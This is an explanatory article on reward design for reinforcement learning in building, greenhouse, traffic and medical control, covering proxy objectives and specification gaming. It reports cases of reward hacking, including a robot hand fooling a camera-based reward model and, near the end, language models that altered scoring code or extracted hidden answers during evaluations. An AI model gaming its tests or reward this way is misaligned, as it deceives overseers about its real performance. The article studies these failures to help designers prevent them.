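# Reward design for reinforcement learning in physical control: resource over-use, unintended actuator use and proxy objectives

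## How a controller learns from reward, and three ways the reward fails

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. The software tries an action, receives a number that scores what followed, and over many trials shifts towards actions that score higher. Engineers have tried the method on chillers, greenhouses, robot arms and traffic lights, where the software controls valves, motors and lamps, and the score represents some mix of comfort, output and cost. Reward design means deciding how to calculate that score. Training optimises only the score, so if a building's owner cares about the electricity bill but the score leaves it out, the bill has no influence on what the software learns.

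### The control loop

Every such system runs in a loop. Sensors measure the *plant*, the equipment and space under control. The learning controller, or *agent*, uses those measurements to choose an action according to its *policy*, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps observations to actions. The action may go straight to an *actuator*, a device the agent can move or switch, such as a valve or pump. Or it may be a *setpoint*, a target value such as a water temperature, which the agent passes to a simpler controller that moves the actuators. The plant responds, the sensors measure it again, and the agent receives a *reward*, one number for that time step.

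Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a loop on the chiller plants of two working facilities. A chiller plant makes the cold water for a large building's air conditioning. Every five minutes, their agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. The building's own management system checked each action for safety and could alter it. The reward was minus the energy the plant had used in those five minutes. In three-month trials, the agent alternated days with a rule-based controller from the equipment maker Trane, and it cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. That seems right, because the trials show that the loop can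 work on real machinery but not how it would perform over years.

An agent that maximised each step's reward separately would never cool a building in the morning to spare it a hot afternoon. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of controllers for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), give the standard form:

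$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and as a rule of thumb the agent looks about that many steps ahead. How much time this covers depends on the length of the step. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, which is about 8.3 hours with five-minute steps and about four days with hourly steps.

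Rewards count for gradually less the later they arrive, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, a reward 8.3 hours away carries 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A reward a day away carries about 6%, and a reward a week away less than two billionths. If running hard today would break a motor next month, even a reward that fully penalized the damage would barely affect today's choice. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses $\gamma = 0.99$ in part of its building-control experiments.

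Luo and colleagues had their agent predict average power over a fixed horizon instead of using discounting, partly because facility managers found this easier to understand. A horizon of 15 minutes was enough for most actions. The order in which the chillers take turns has effects that last for weeks, and the team did not let the agent decide it.

### Energy and comfort in one number

Luo and colleagues rewarded energy savings alone and protected comfort with separate limits. Many building studies put both into a single weighted sum:

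$$r_t = -\,w\,E_t - (1-w)\,D_t$$

$E_t$ is the energy or power used in the step, $D_t$ is the discomfort, and the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. Both terms are negative, so the best possible reward is zero. This is the default reward in *Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024), an open-source testbed for building control. Its discomfort term is the number of degrees by which a room lies outside a chosen comfort range, and is zero inside that range. Because watts and degrees are different units, Sinergym multiplies each term by a scaling constant. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) keeps the default weight of 0.5 for most of its experiments.

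This form is still in use. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* tries twelve weights on its comfort term, from 0.02 to 2. *PIRS* (2026) adds a third term for electricity price or carbon intensity. It also replaces degrees with the predicted mean vote, an index of how warm or cold people feel that accounts for humidity, air speed and clothing as well as temperature.

An example with invented numbers shows how the agent responds to such a sum. Let 10,000 watts count as one point of energy, let one degree outside the comfort range count as one point of discomfort, and set $w = 0.5$. Running the cooling hard draws 12,000 watts and keeps the room in range, for a reward of $-0.5 \times 1.2 = -0.6$. Coasting draws 2,000 watts and lets the room drift 0.8 degrees too warm, for a reward of $-(0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8) = -0.5$. If those are the only options and nothing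 later depends on them, the agent coasts. The rewards would be the same if the room were a hospital ward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write that the agent "maximises the reward exactly as written", so the designer's reasons for caring about temperature affect it only through the weight and the scaling constants.

Campoy-Nieves and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a simulated data centre with a permitted range of 16 to 27 °C. The building's default controller used fixed setpoints of 20 and 23 °C. The trained agents let temperatures run closer to the limits and in several months used 15–18% less energy than the simple controllers. This behaviour fit the reward, which scored a room just inside the limit as highly on comfort as a room in the middle. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the operator meant that any temperature within the limit was acceptable, or expected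 the controller to stay well away from the limit as a careful technician would.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated but misses the outcome its author intended (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything.

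Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute ran into this problem in 1998 while training a controller to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the controller for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

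*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda of five problems and traced two of them, side effects and reward hacking, to a wrong objective function. Side effects arise, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), because an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects". This is the central warning for designers of building controls, because any reward short enough to write down leaves out most of the building.

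Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of reward failure by 2020. Those they describe come from games and simulated robots, so they show how varied the failures are but give little evidence of how often they happen in real plants. More cases have since come from software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that language models working on programming tasks had altered the code that scored them.

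### Three failures in physical control

A controller uses too much energy, water or fuel when its reward includes no penalty for using them, or too small a one. A tenant whose rent includes heating may cool a stuffy room by opening the window and leaving the radiator on. Similarly, a greenhouse controller rewarded only for crop growth will run the heating with the vents open if the crop grows slightly faster that way.

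In unintended actuator use, the agent reaches its objective with a device that the designer installed for another purpose. A hotel guest does this by running the hot shower to warm a cold bathroom. The shower works as a heater, and the guest pays nothing extra for the water. For an agent, this would be an *unpriced action*, one whose real cost does not appear in the reward.

A reward can fail when it is based on a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity used in place of the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, a call-centre clerk whose bonus depends on the number of calls closed hangs up on difficult callers. In a building, the proxy may be the reading of one thermostat, and an agent can reach the target reading by chilling the air around that thermostat while the far end of the room stays hot.

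The failures overlap (the guest's shower also wastes hot water), but a designer fixes them in different places. Charging for energy would not correct a badly placed thermostat, and a guest with a better thermostat could still run the shower for free.

Unexpected behaviour can also be an improvement. In the chiller trials, the agent sometimes made the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, colder than the old controller did. The towers drew more power, but the chillers ran more efficiently and the plant used less energy overall. Luo and colleagues list this among the agent's improvements. It was an improvement because the reward counted the whole plant's energy use. If the reward had counted only the chillers' energy, the agent could have run the towers at full power without penalty, and the plant might have used more energy overall.

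### A bad reward or a bad learner

A controller that has simply learned badly scores low on its own reward, whereas in all three failures above the agent scores well on its reward but poorly on the true objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds built around this distinction. Each world has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers intended. A world poses a specification problem if the two differ, and a robustness problem if they agree and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

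In the Sinergym experiments, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues trained three algorithms on the same reward in the same simulated data centre, for 40 simulated years each. PPO earned the best and steadiest rewards, while SAC ended roughly level with the simple controllers. The reward was identical, so it cannot explain why SAC learned less well than PPO. Luo and colleagues had a different learning problem. At first, their network's predictions of energy use did not depend on the agent's actions, because the old controller had hardly varied those actions and the records held little information about their effects. The team fixed this by changing the network's inputs and training data.

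Energy use alone does not show whether a controller's fault lies in its reward or its learning. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an agent by Silvestri and co-workers that, in simulation, matched an idealised predictive controller on temperature but used 29% more energy. The reward may have penalised energy too little, or the agent may have missed a way to earn the same reward with less energy. Scoring both controllers on the agent's own reward could distinguish these explanations. If the predictive controller earns more, the agent has learned badly, but if the agent earns more despite using more energy, the fault probably lies in the reward.

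A weak learning algorithm can also hide a bad reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A reward that caused no trouble for years can therefore start to fail when someone upgrades only the algorithm.

### Why physical plants are a hard setting

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) notes that bad actions in a simulator have no consequences. On a real plant, every trial uses power and adds operating hours to a machine. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester observe in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that almost all physical systems can destroy or degrade themselves, and that sensors seldom measure the wear on a motor or the build-up in a pipe. Without those measurements, it is hard to design a reward that penalizes the damage.

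Learning on a real plant is also slow. Luo and colleagues took a reading every five minutes, which gave them around 300 samples a day, and the facility managers expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks. Each Sinergym agent received 40 years of experience, which is longer than any building owner will wait. Most developers therefore train in simulation. An earlier review, cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, found that only 11% of the building-control studies it covered had reached a real building.

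Simulators add another hazard because the controller receives no penalty for effects the simulation leaves out. For example, a building simulator that doesn't model compressor wear gives no penalty for starting the compressor fifty times a day. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this more to the designer's false assumption about the physics than to the software bug itself, and they expect such assumptions to cause trouble outside simulators too.

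A reward can also omit rules that operators know but have never written down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that operators often assume a system's safety constraints without stating them. After long discussions with Trane and the facility managers, Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on the measurements. The managers could tell at once whether a situation broke a rule, but listing the rules beforehand was much harder, and nobody had ever asked them to do it. One rule was that a chiller should not switch on or off more than once every two hours. A reward equal to negative energy use does not include that rule, so an agent with no other guidance would switch the chiller whenever doing so saved power.

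## Deciding what to measure: quantities that stand in for the goal

After writing down every operating rule, the designer still has to choose the quantity that the agent will try to increase. Some goals can be measured directly, such as the reduction in energy use that Luo and colleagues wanted from their chiller plants. Comfort, crop quality and an easy journey are harder to measure, so designers reward a related quantity, called a proxy objective, such as air temperature, leaf area or average speed.

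### Wrong weight, wrong quantity, wrong area

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty proxies by how they differ from the true objective. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little hard acceleration, which burns fuel. If its reward penalizes hard acceleration too lightly, the cars will race between junctions to save seconds. A designer can make the same mistake when setting the weight $w$ between energy and comfort in a building reward.

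An *ontological* misspecification uses a different quantity to express the same idea. Congestion can mean long journeys or slow cars, and a designer who rewards average speed assumes that faster traffic always means shorter journeys. Rewarding air temperature when the owner cares whether people feel cold is a similar substitution.

A reward has a *scope* misspecification when it is measured over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, a controller can improve the readings by holding cars back on local streets. If an office has sensors only in its open-plan area, the agent isn't rewarded for keeping the meeting rooms comfortable. Correcting the scope may require buying sensors, rather than just editing one number as when correcting a weight.

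### Nine faulty proxies

To see how much damage such faults do, Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: highway traffic, a COVID epidemic in which the agent sets the level of restrictions, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, which the agents never received. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by two to four orders of magnitude.

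| Setting | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Was there a sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
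| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward suddenly dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of it in the trend.

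Only one of the four misweighted proxies did damage, whereas three of the four ontological proxies and the only scope error did. Nine cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the researchers chose both the proxy and the true reward in each case. The pattern is still plausible, because a proxy with a wrong weight gives the agent some reward for everything the designer wants, while one with a missing or substituted term may give none for part of it.

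Increases in capability other than network size could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training at first improved both rewards and then lowered the true one. Larger networks had done no harm with the same kind of fault. In traffic, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward roughly unchanged and reduced the true reward. In the epidemic, more testing of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward. Each of these checks covers only one setting. Still, a building engineer would regard finer valve positions and better sensors as routine upgrades, and would not expect either to expose a fault in the reward.

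Greater capability sometimes helped. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and so passed more checkpoints, which earned points. (Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.)

Whether the epidemic result counts as a failure depends heavily on the choice of true objective. The larger network imposed restrictions sooner than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was a failure only because the true reward also penalised the political damage from restricting people before they could see many others falling ill, and a health minister might still consider it good policy.

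These experiments gave the first systematic support for the worry Krakovna and colleagues raised in 2020 that a better learner finds loopholes a weaker one misses. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran the traffic, epidemic and glucose settings and again found that agents trained on the proxy did badly on the true reward. They did not vary the agents' capability, so their results do not test whether the failures are linked to it.

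### The car that never merges

In the traffic case with the speed proxy, an on-ramp joins a straight highway. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. It observes the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars just ahead of and behind them. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed.

An agent with a small neural network merged its cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly, but an agent with a larger network stopped its cars on the ramp and left their passengers stuck. The average speed rose because the highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to make room for merging cars.

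An example with invented numbers shows why the proxy rewards this. Suppose one of ten cars blocks the ramp at 0 m/s while the other nine drive at 30 m/s. The average speed is $(9 \times 30 + 0)/10 = 27$ m/s. If all ten merge and drive at 20 m/s, the average is 20 m/s. Blocking the ramp earns a higher reward than merging at any speed below 27 m/s, even though the stopped car never arrives.

Now suppose each car has to cover 3 km. At 20 m/s, each takes 150 seconds, for a total of 1,500 seconds. With the ramp blocked, nine cars take 100 seconds each, for a total of 900, and the stopped car adds however long it has waited. The two totals are equal after ten minutes. After that, the total with the ramp blocked is higher and keeps growing while the car waits. In a five-minute test, the blockage would have looked better on commute time as well, so even the right quantity can mislead if the designer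 measures it too briefly.

In the rerun by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward was minus the total commute time of all vehicles. The agent trained on average speed scored about −57,400, while a policy modelled on ordinary human driving scored about −2,300, so total commute time was about 25 times as long under the proxy. An agent trained directly on the true reward scored about −900. Since training in the same simulator could produce a good controller, the fault was in the proxy reward.

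Average speed was a reasonable choice. When Laidlaw and colleagues simulated human-like driving, higher average speeds were clearly associated with shorter commutes, because human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and goal from their own agents' runs. It was negative for average speed and positive in the other settings they checked. Agents did not exploit the most highly correlated proxies, but a positive correlation did not always prevent reward hacking.

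A proxy chosen from a building's records may stop tracking comfort when a new agent takes control. Suppose ten years of logs show that occupants complain less when the return-air temperature is steady. The logs cover only conditions that arose under the old controller, and the new agent may create conditions where occupants are uncomfortable even though the return air is steady. A strong historical correlation therefore makes a proxy worth considering, but doesn't justify training on it without further checks.

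### Saving money on insulin

The glucose setting uses a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration to model patients with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent reads the past four hours of glucose levels and insulin doses, then decides how much insulin to give. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy emphasizes spending less on insulin.

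Insulin costs money at every step, but its benefit to the patient arrives later, in a quantity that the proxy neglects, so the agent gains by giving less. Trained on the proxy alone, it scored −599,000 on health, against −72,600 for the base policy. The researchers also show a policy whose individual doses stay close to the base policy's and are only slightly smaller on average, yet the reductions add up and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range. An operator who checked each dose for anything unusual could easily miss this, just as a heating engineer could miss a controller that lowers every setpoint by a fraction of a degree.

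Pan and colleagues had done the reverse, using a medical index of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar as the proxy and the patient's expected bill as the true reward. They priced an emergency-room visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger network reduced the risk further than the smaller one but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

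Before choosing a proxy, the designer has to decide whose objective it should represent. One experiment used health as a proxy for cost and the other did the reverse, and both proxies failed by the researchers' own standard. A hospital is unlikely to call lower risk at a higher price a failure, but a patient who cannot afford the insulin might.

### Good readings without good results

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored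 on average 20% more than human players.

The score counter worked correctly, but OpenAI had chosen a quantity that differed from the goal, so a more accurate counter would not have changed the outcome. Like the use of average speed, this was an ontological error.

In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using rewards from a model of human judgments. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the robot tricked the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which presents this training method, human raters compared pairs of video clips and were told to judge only events "you actually witness in the clip". This rule sensibly discourages guesswork, but it ties the reward to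 what one camera shows, and from one angle a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. A second camera would probably have prevented this trick.

In a test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but if it stands in a certain spot, all the tomatoes look watered and it gets the proxy reward as if they were. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on that proxy, its true score was 2.35, compared with 5.86 for their base policy.

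Both kinds of failure can occur in buildings. If an agent chills only the air around a thermostat, the reading no longer represents the room's temperature, and a second thermostat across the room would reveal the discrepancy. If the owner's real concern is humidity, adding thermostats won't help because they don't measure it.

### The cleaning robot that hides dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, measures the exact gap between a proxy reward and the true reward in a world of 25 cells containing four units of dirt and a disposal bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, while the true reward counts only the units of dirt that reach the bin.

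Before training anything, Osei wrote two simple policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt with the rug and ended every run with the maximum score of 24 on the sensor-based proxy and a true score of 0. The other carried dirt to the bin and averaged 3.6 on the true reward, but its average proxy score was slightly lower, at 23.9.

Osei then trained one agent on the sensor's reward alone and another with an added penalty. The penalty was one unit each time the agent covered dirt, plus one more if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Both agents finished with a reported proxy score of 23, but the agent without the penalty covered two units of dirt and delivered none, while the agent with the penalty delivered two of the four units and covered none.

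Over any episode in this world, the totals obey an identity:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}$$

Here "proxy" means the rise in the sensor's count from the start of the episode to the end. We can prove that the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost by considering each unit of dirt. If the robot covers a unit, or picks it up and never delivers it, the count and the cost each rise by one. If the robot delivers it, the count rises by one at pickup and the true reward rises by one at the bin. Dirt that the robot leaves alone adds nothing to any total. Since the equality holds for every unit, it holds for the episode.

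The cost therefore equals the amount by which the sensor overstates the robot's work. If a hard cap kept the cost from exceeding a limit $K$, the true total could never fall more than $K$ below the proxy total. Osei proved this but did not test it, because the agent was trained with a fixed penalty and no hard cap.

The reported figures are not quite consistent. For the penalised agent, the identity is $3 = 2 + 1$. With no covering, a cost of 1 must mean the robot ended the episode holding a unit of dirt, yet the paper describes the agent as free of such behaviour. For the other agent, the identity is $2 = 0 + 2$, but the sensor starts at 20, so a rise of 2 should give a final score of 22, not the reported 23. Neither inconsistency affects the proof, but both make the experiment a less convincing check on it.

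The study has other limits that matter more for a designer. It is one author's preprint, and both agents trained on a single fixed layout. The penalty targets exploits that the author already knew about, so it does not protect against unknown ones. It also requires the designer to observe when the robot covers dirt, which the cheap sensor cannot do. The improved agent trained for 800 episodes, compared with the other agent's 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the agent with no penalty. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the agent seems to have learned much of how to deliver it from the demonstrations.

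Gaming of this kind also occurs outside small networks in toy worlds. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimate that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR notes that prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so this result alone cannot show whether capability causes gaming.

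### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

A designer might accept a proxy that ignores part of the goal, provided that it never points the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such a proxy can exist. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and let $J_2(\pi)$ be its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

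$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy and harms the goal. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions partly at random, only if one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem allows both. Neither case helps the designer much, because an agent learns nothing from a reward that gives every policy the same return, and finding a proxy that ranks policies exactly as the true objective does is as hard as writing down that objective.

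The reason is that returns are linear in how often a policy does each thing:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times policy $\pi$ takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. A small change in the policy changes these visit counts slightly. For each reward function, one direction of change in the counts increases the total reward fastest. If this direction differs between the proxy and the goal, some small change increases the proxy reward but reduces the goal reward. A set of policies that allows small changes in every direction will include a policy that makes this change.

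Skalse and colleagues show that the same result holds even if the set is limited to policies close to the best on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. Each of these sets still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction and remain in the set.

The result is different when the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Suppose a building manager allows it to choose only among four fixed ventilation schedules. There is then always some proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward and that never reverses the order of any two schedules, provided that the schedules' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to correct the original theorem. The designer's own proxy may not have this property, but four schedules form only six pairs, so anyone who can estimate each schedule's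 true value can check.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. Few people would guess, without comparing the totals, that leaving out a second room makes the proxy hackable.

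Most learning controllers have many possible policies. A network that selects among valve settings with adjustable probabilities has infinitely many, even if the designer narrows the valve's range from 0–100% to 20–80%. Such a limit can still be well worth having. A rule that no car may wait on the ramp for more than 30 seconds would prevent the permanent blockage, even if average speed and commute time still ranked policies differently in less serious cases.

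The theorem also does not show how much damage a hackable proxy will do. One reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the agent is to find them. If an owner's ideal weight on energy is 0.6 and the designer uses 0.5, the two rewards are almost certainly hackable, though the loss might be a few pence a day. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In the 2022 experiments, four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew.

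Laidlaw and colleagues propose a test that suits an existing plant better. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and they define hacking as when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is the plant's existing controller, hacking means that the owner would have been better off keeping it. The test requires some way to score the true reward, at least occasionally.

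Even a perfect reward can mislead an agent that trains in an imperfect simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that errors in the simulated physics, like errors in the reward, can reverse the ranking of two policies. It also finds that limiting the choice to a short list of policies protects less against simulator errors than against reward errors, because the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy do not guarantee a useful simulator that preserves the ranking.

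### A procedure for choosing the measurement

The designer should first write down the true objective in plain words, without mentioning any sensor. For a classroom, the objective might be that pupils have fresh air during lessons at a reasonable energy cost. The designer should then specify the measurement exactly, including which sensor it uses, where that sensor is, and over what period the program averages the readings. For the classroom, the measurement might be the daily average reading of one carbon dioxide sensor beside the door. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so a high reading suggests stale air.

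The designer then lists ways the reading could improve without the air improving, and vice versa. The errors described above can help in finding them: wrong weights, a substitute quantity, the wrong area or hours, and a sensor that the agent can influence.

| What the agent could do | Sensor's daily average | Pupils' air |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilate heavily at night and little during lessons | Better | Worse |
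| Direct fresh air at the door | Better | Little change |
| Ventilate the far end of the room | Little change | Better |
| Bring in outside air that carries wildfire smoke | Better | Worse |

In the night-time entry, the agent can also save energy in hot weather by ventilating when the outside air is cool. As an invented example, take a school day with eight hours of lessons. A sensible controller holds the room at 800 parts per million (ppm) during lessons and 600 ppm otherwise, for a daily average of about 667 ppm. An agent that lets the room rise to 1,100 ppm during lessons and flushes it down to 420 ppm for the other 16 hours averages about 647 ppm. It scores better on the proxy and uses less energy, but the pupils breathe staler air. If the reward counts only lesson hours, the sensible controller scores better on air quality, with 800 ppm against 1,100 ppm.

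That change does not address the air directed at the door, but a sensor in the exhaust duct or a second one across the room might. The smoke entry requires measuring a different quantity, because carbon dioxide is a poor indicator of smoke.

The list should run in both directions. For example, the agent would earn almost nothing for ventilating the far end of the room, which is a real improvement, so it would have little reason to learn to do it. Skalse and colleagues also warn that simple behaviour of this kind can appear early in training, while the true reward is still high, and lead the designer to trust a proxy that fails later.

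For the worst entries, the designer can write the cheating policy by hand and compare its score with that of a policy that does the task as intended, as Osei did before training the cleaning robot. If the cheating policy scores as well, the measurement needs to be changed before training starts. This test catches only the cheats that somebody thought of. Osei could include covering dirt with the rug because it was one of the robot's six actions. An agent controlling a building has many more actions, and some of the devices that can shift a sensor's reading may be missing from the designer's list.

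## Listing every action the agent has, including unintended ones

An actuator inventory is a table with one row for each *channel*, meaning each number or on/off command that the agent can set. The designer fills it in before setting any penalties in the reward, because they can't penalize the use of a device they haven't listed.

### Filling in the table

The control software's list of commands is a better starting point than the project description, which usually names only the devices the project is about. If a command changes a setpoint, its entry should include every device that responds to the change. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta et al., 2022) presents a chiller-plant simulator in which changing the chilled-water setpoint also changes the compressor's speed.

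For each channel, the designer records:

- what the designer intends it to do
- what else it does physically, such as adding heat, moisture, noise or light, or shifting a sensor's reading
- what it really costs to use
- whether the reward contains that cost
- whether the simulator models the effects and the cost

The entry for an action's resource use may need a formula. In the chiller simulator, a pump's flow is proportional to its speed, but its power rises with the cube of the speed, so doubling the speed doubles the flow and multiplies the power by eight.

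Each row should also give the permitted range. Chervonyi and colleagues list eight channels with a default, a minimum and a maximum for each, and the number of running chillers can go from 0 to 3. Their basic reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{W/\alpha + 1}$$

where $W$ is the plant's power use and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, about 1,000 kW for industrial chillers. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the plant draws no power, so without further limits the best policy is to run no chillers at all. In a version that offered a choice of 0 or 1, every agent learned this within about 100 training steps. The researchers set it as a deliberately easy exercise. In another, the agent chose the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, and the best policy was the top of the permitted range, 75 °F (24 °C), which is about as warm as the rooms the water is supposed to cool. If the reward leaves out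 a channel's purpose, the end of the range may decide what the agent does.

After checking each channel on its own, the designer checks them in pairs. Six channels make 15 pairs, few enough to go through by hand. For each pair, the designer asks whether one device can counteract the other, as open vents counteract heating, or replace it, as lamps can provide heat in place of a boiler.

If the reward leaves out a real downside of an action, the reward needs to change. When the simulator leaves out an effect, the fix is a better simulator or a limit on the action channel. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed rewards and poorly constrained training environments, but acknowledges that it is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

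### Heating a greenhouse with its lamps

Suppose a greenhouse needs 10 kWh of heat on a cold night. Its boiler is 90% efficient, so it burns $10/0.9 = 11.1$ kWh of gas. The lamps can supply the same heat from 10 kWh of electricity, if we ignore the little light that escapes through the glass. We use invented prices of €0.08 per kWh for gas and €0.25 per kWh for electricity.

| | Boiler | Lamps |
|---|---|---|
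| Energy bought | 11.1 kWh of gas | 10 kWh of electricity |
| Grower's bill | €0.89 | €2.50 |
| Reward if only gas has a price | −0.89 | 0 |
| Reward if both have a price | −0.89 | −2.50 |

If the reward includes only the cost of gas, the agent heats with the lamps and the grower's bill nearly triples. The designer may have thought of the lamps only as a light source and so left them out of the heating cost. Including the cost of both gas and electricity makes the boiler the better choice again, without any rule about which device to use.

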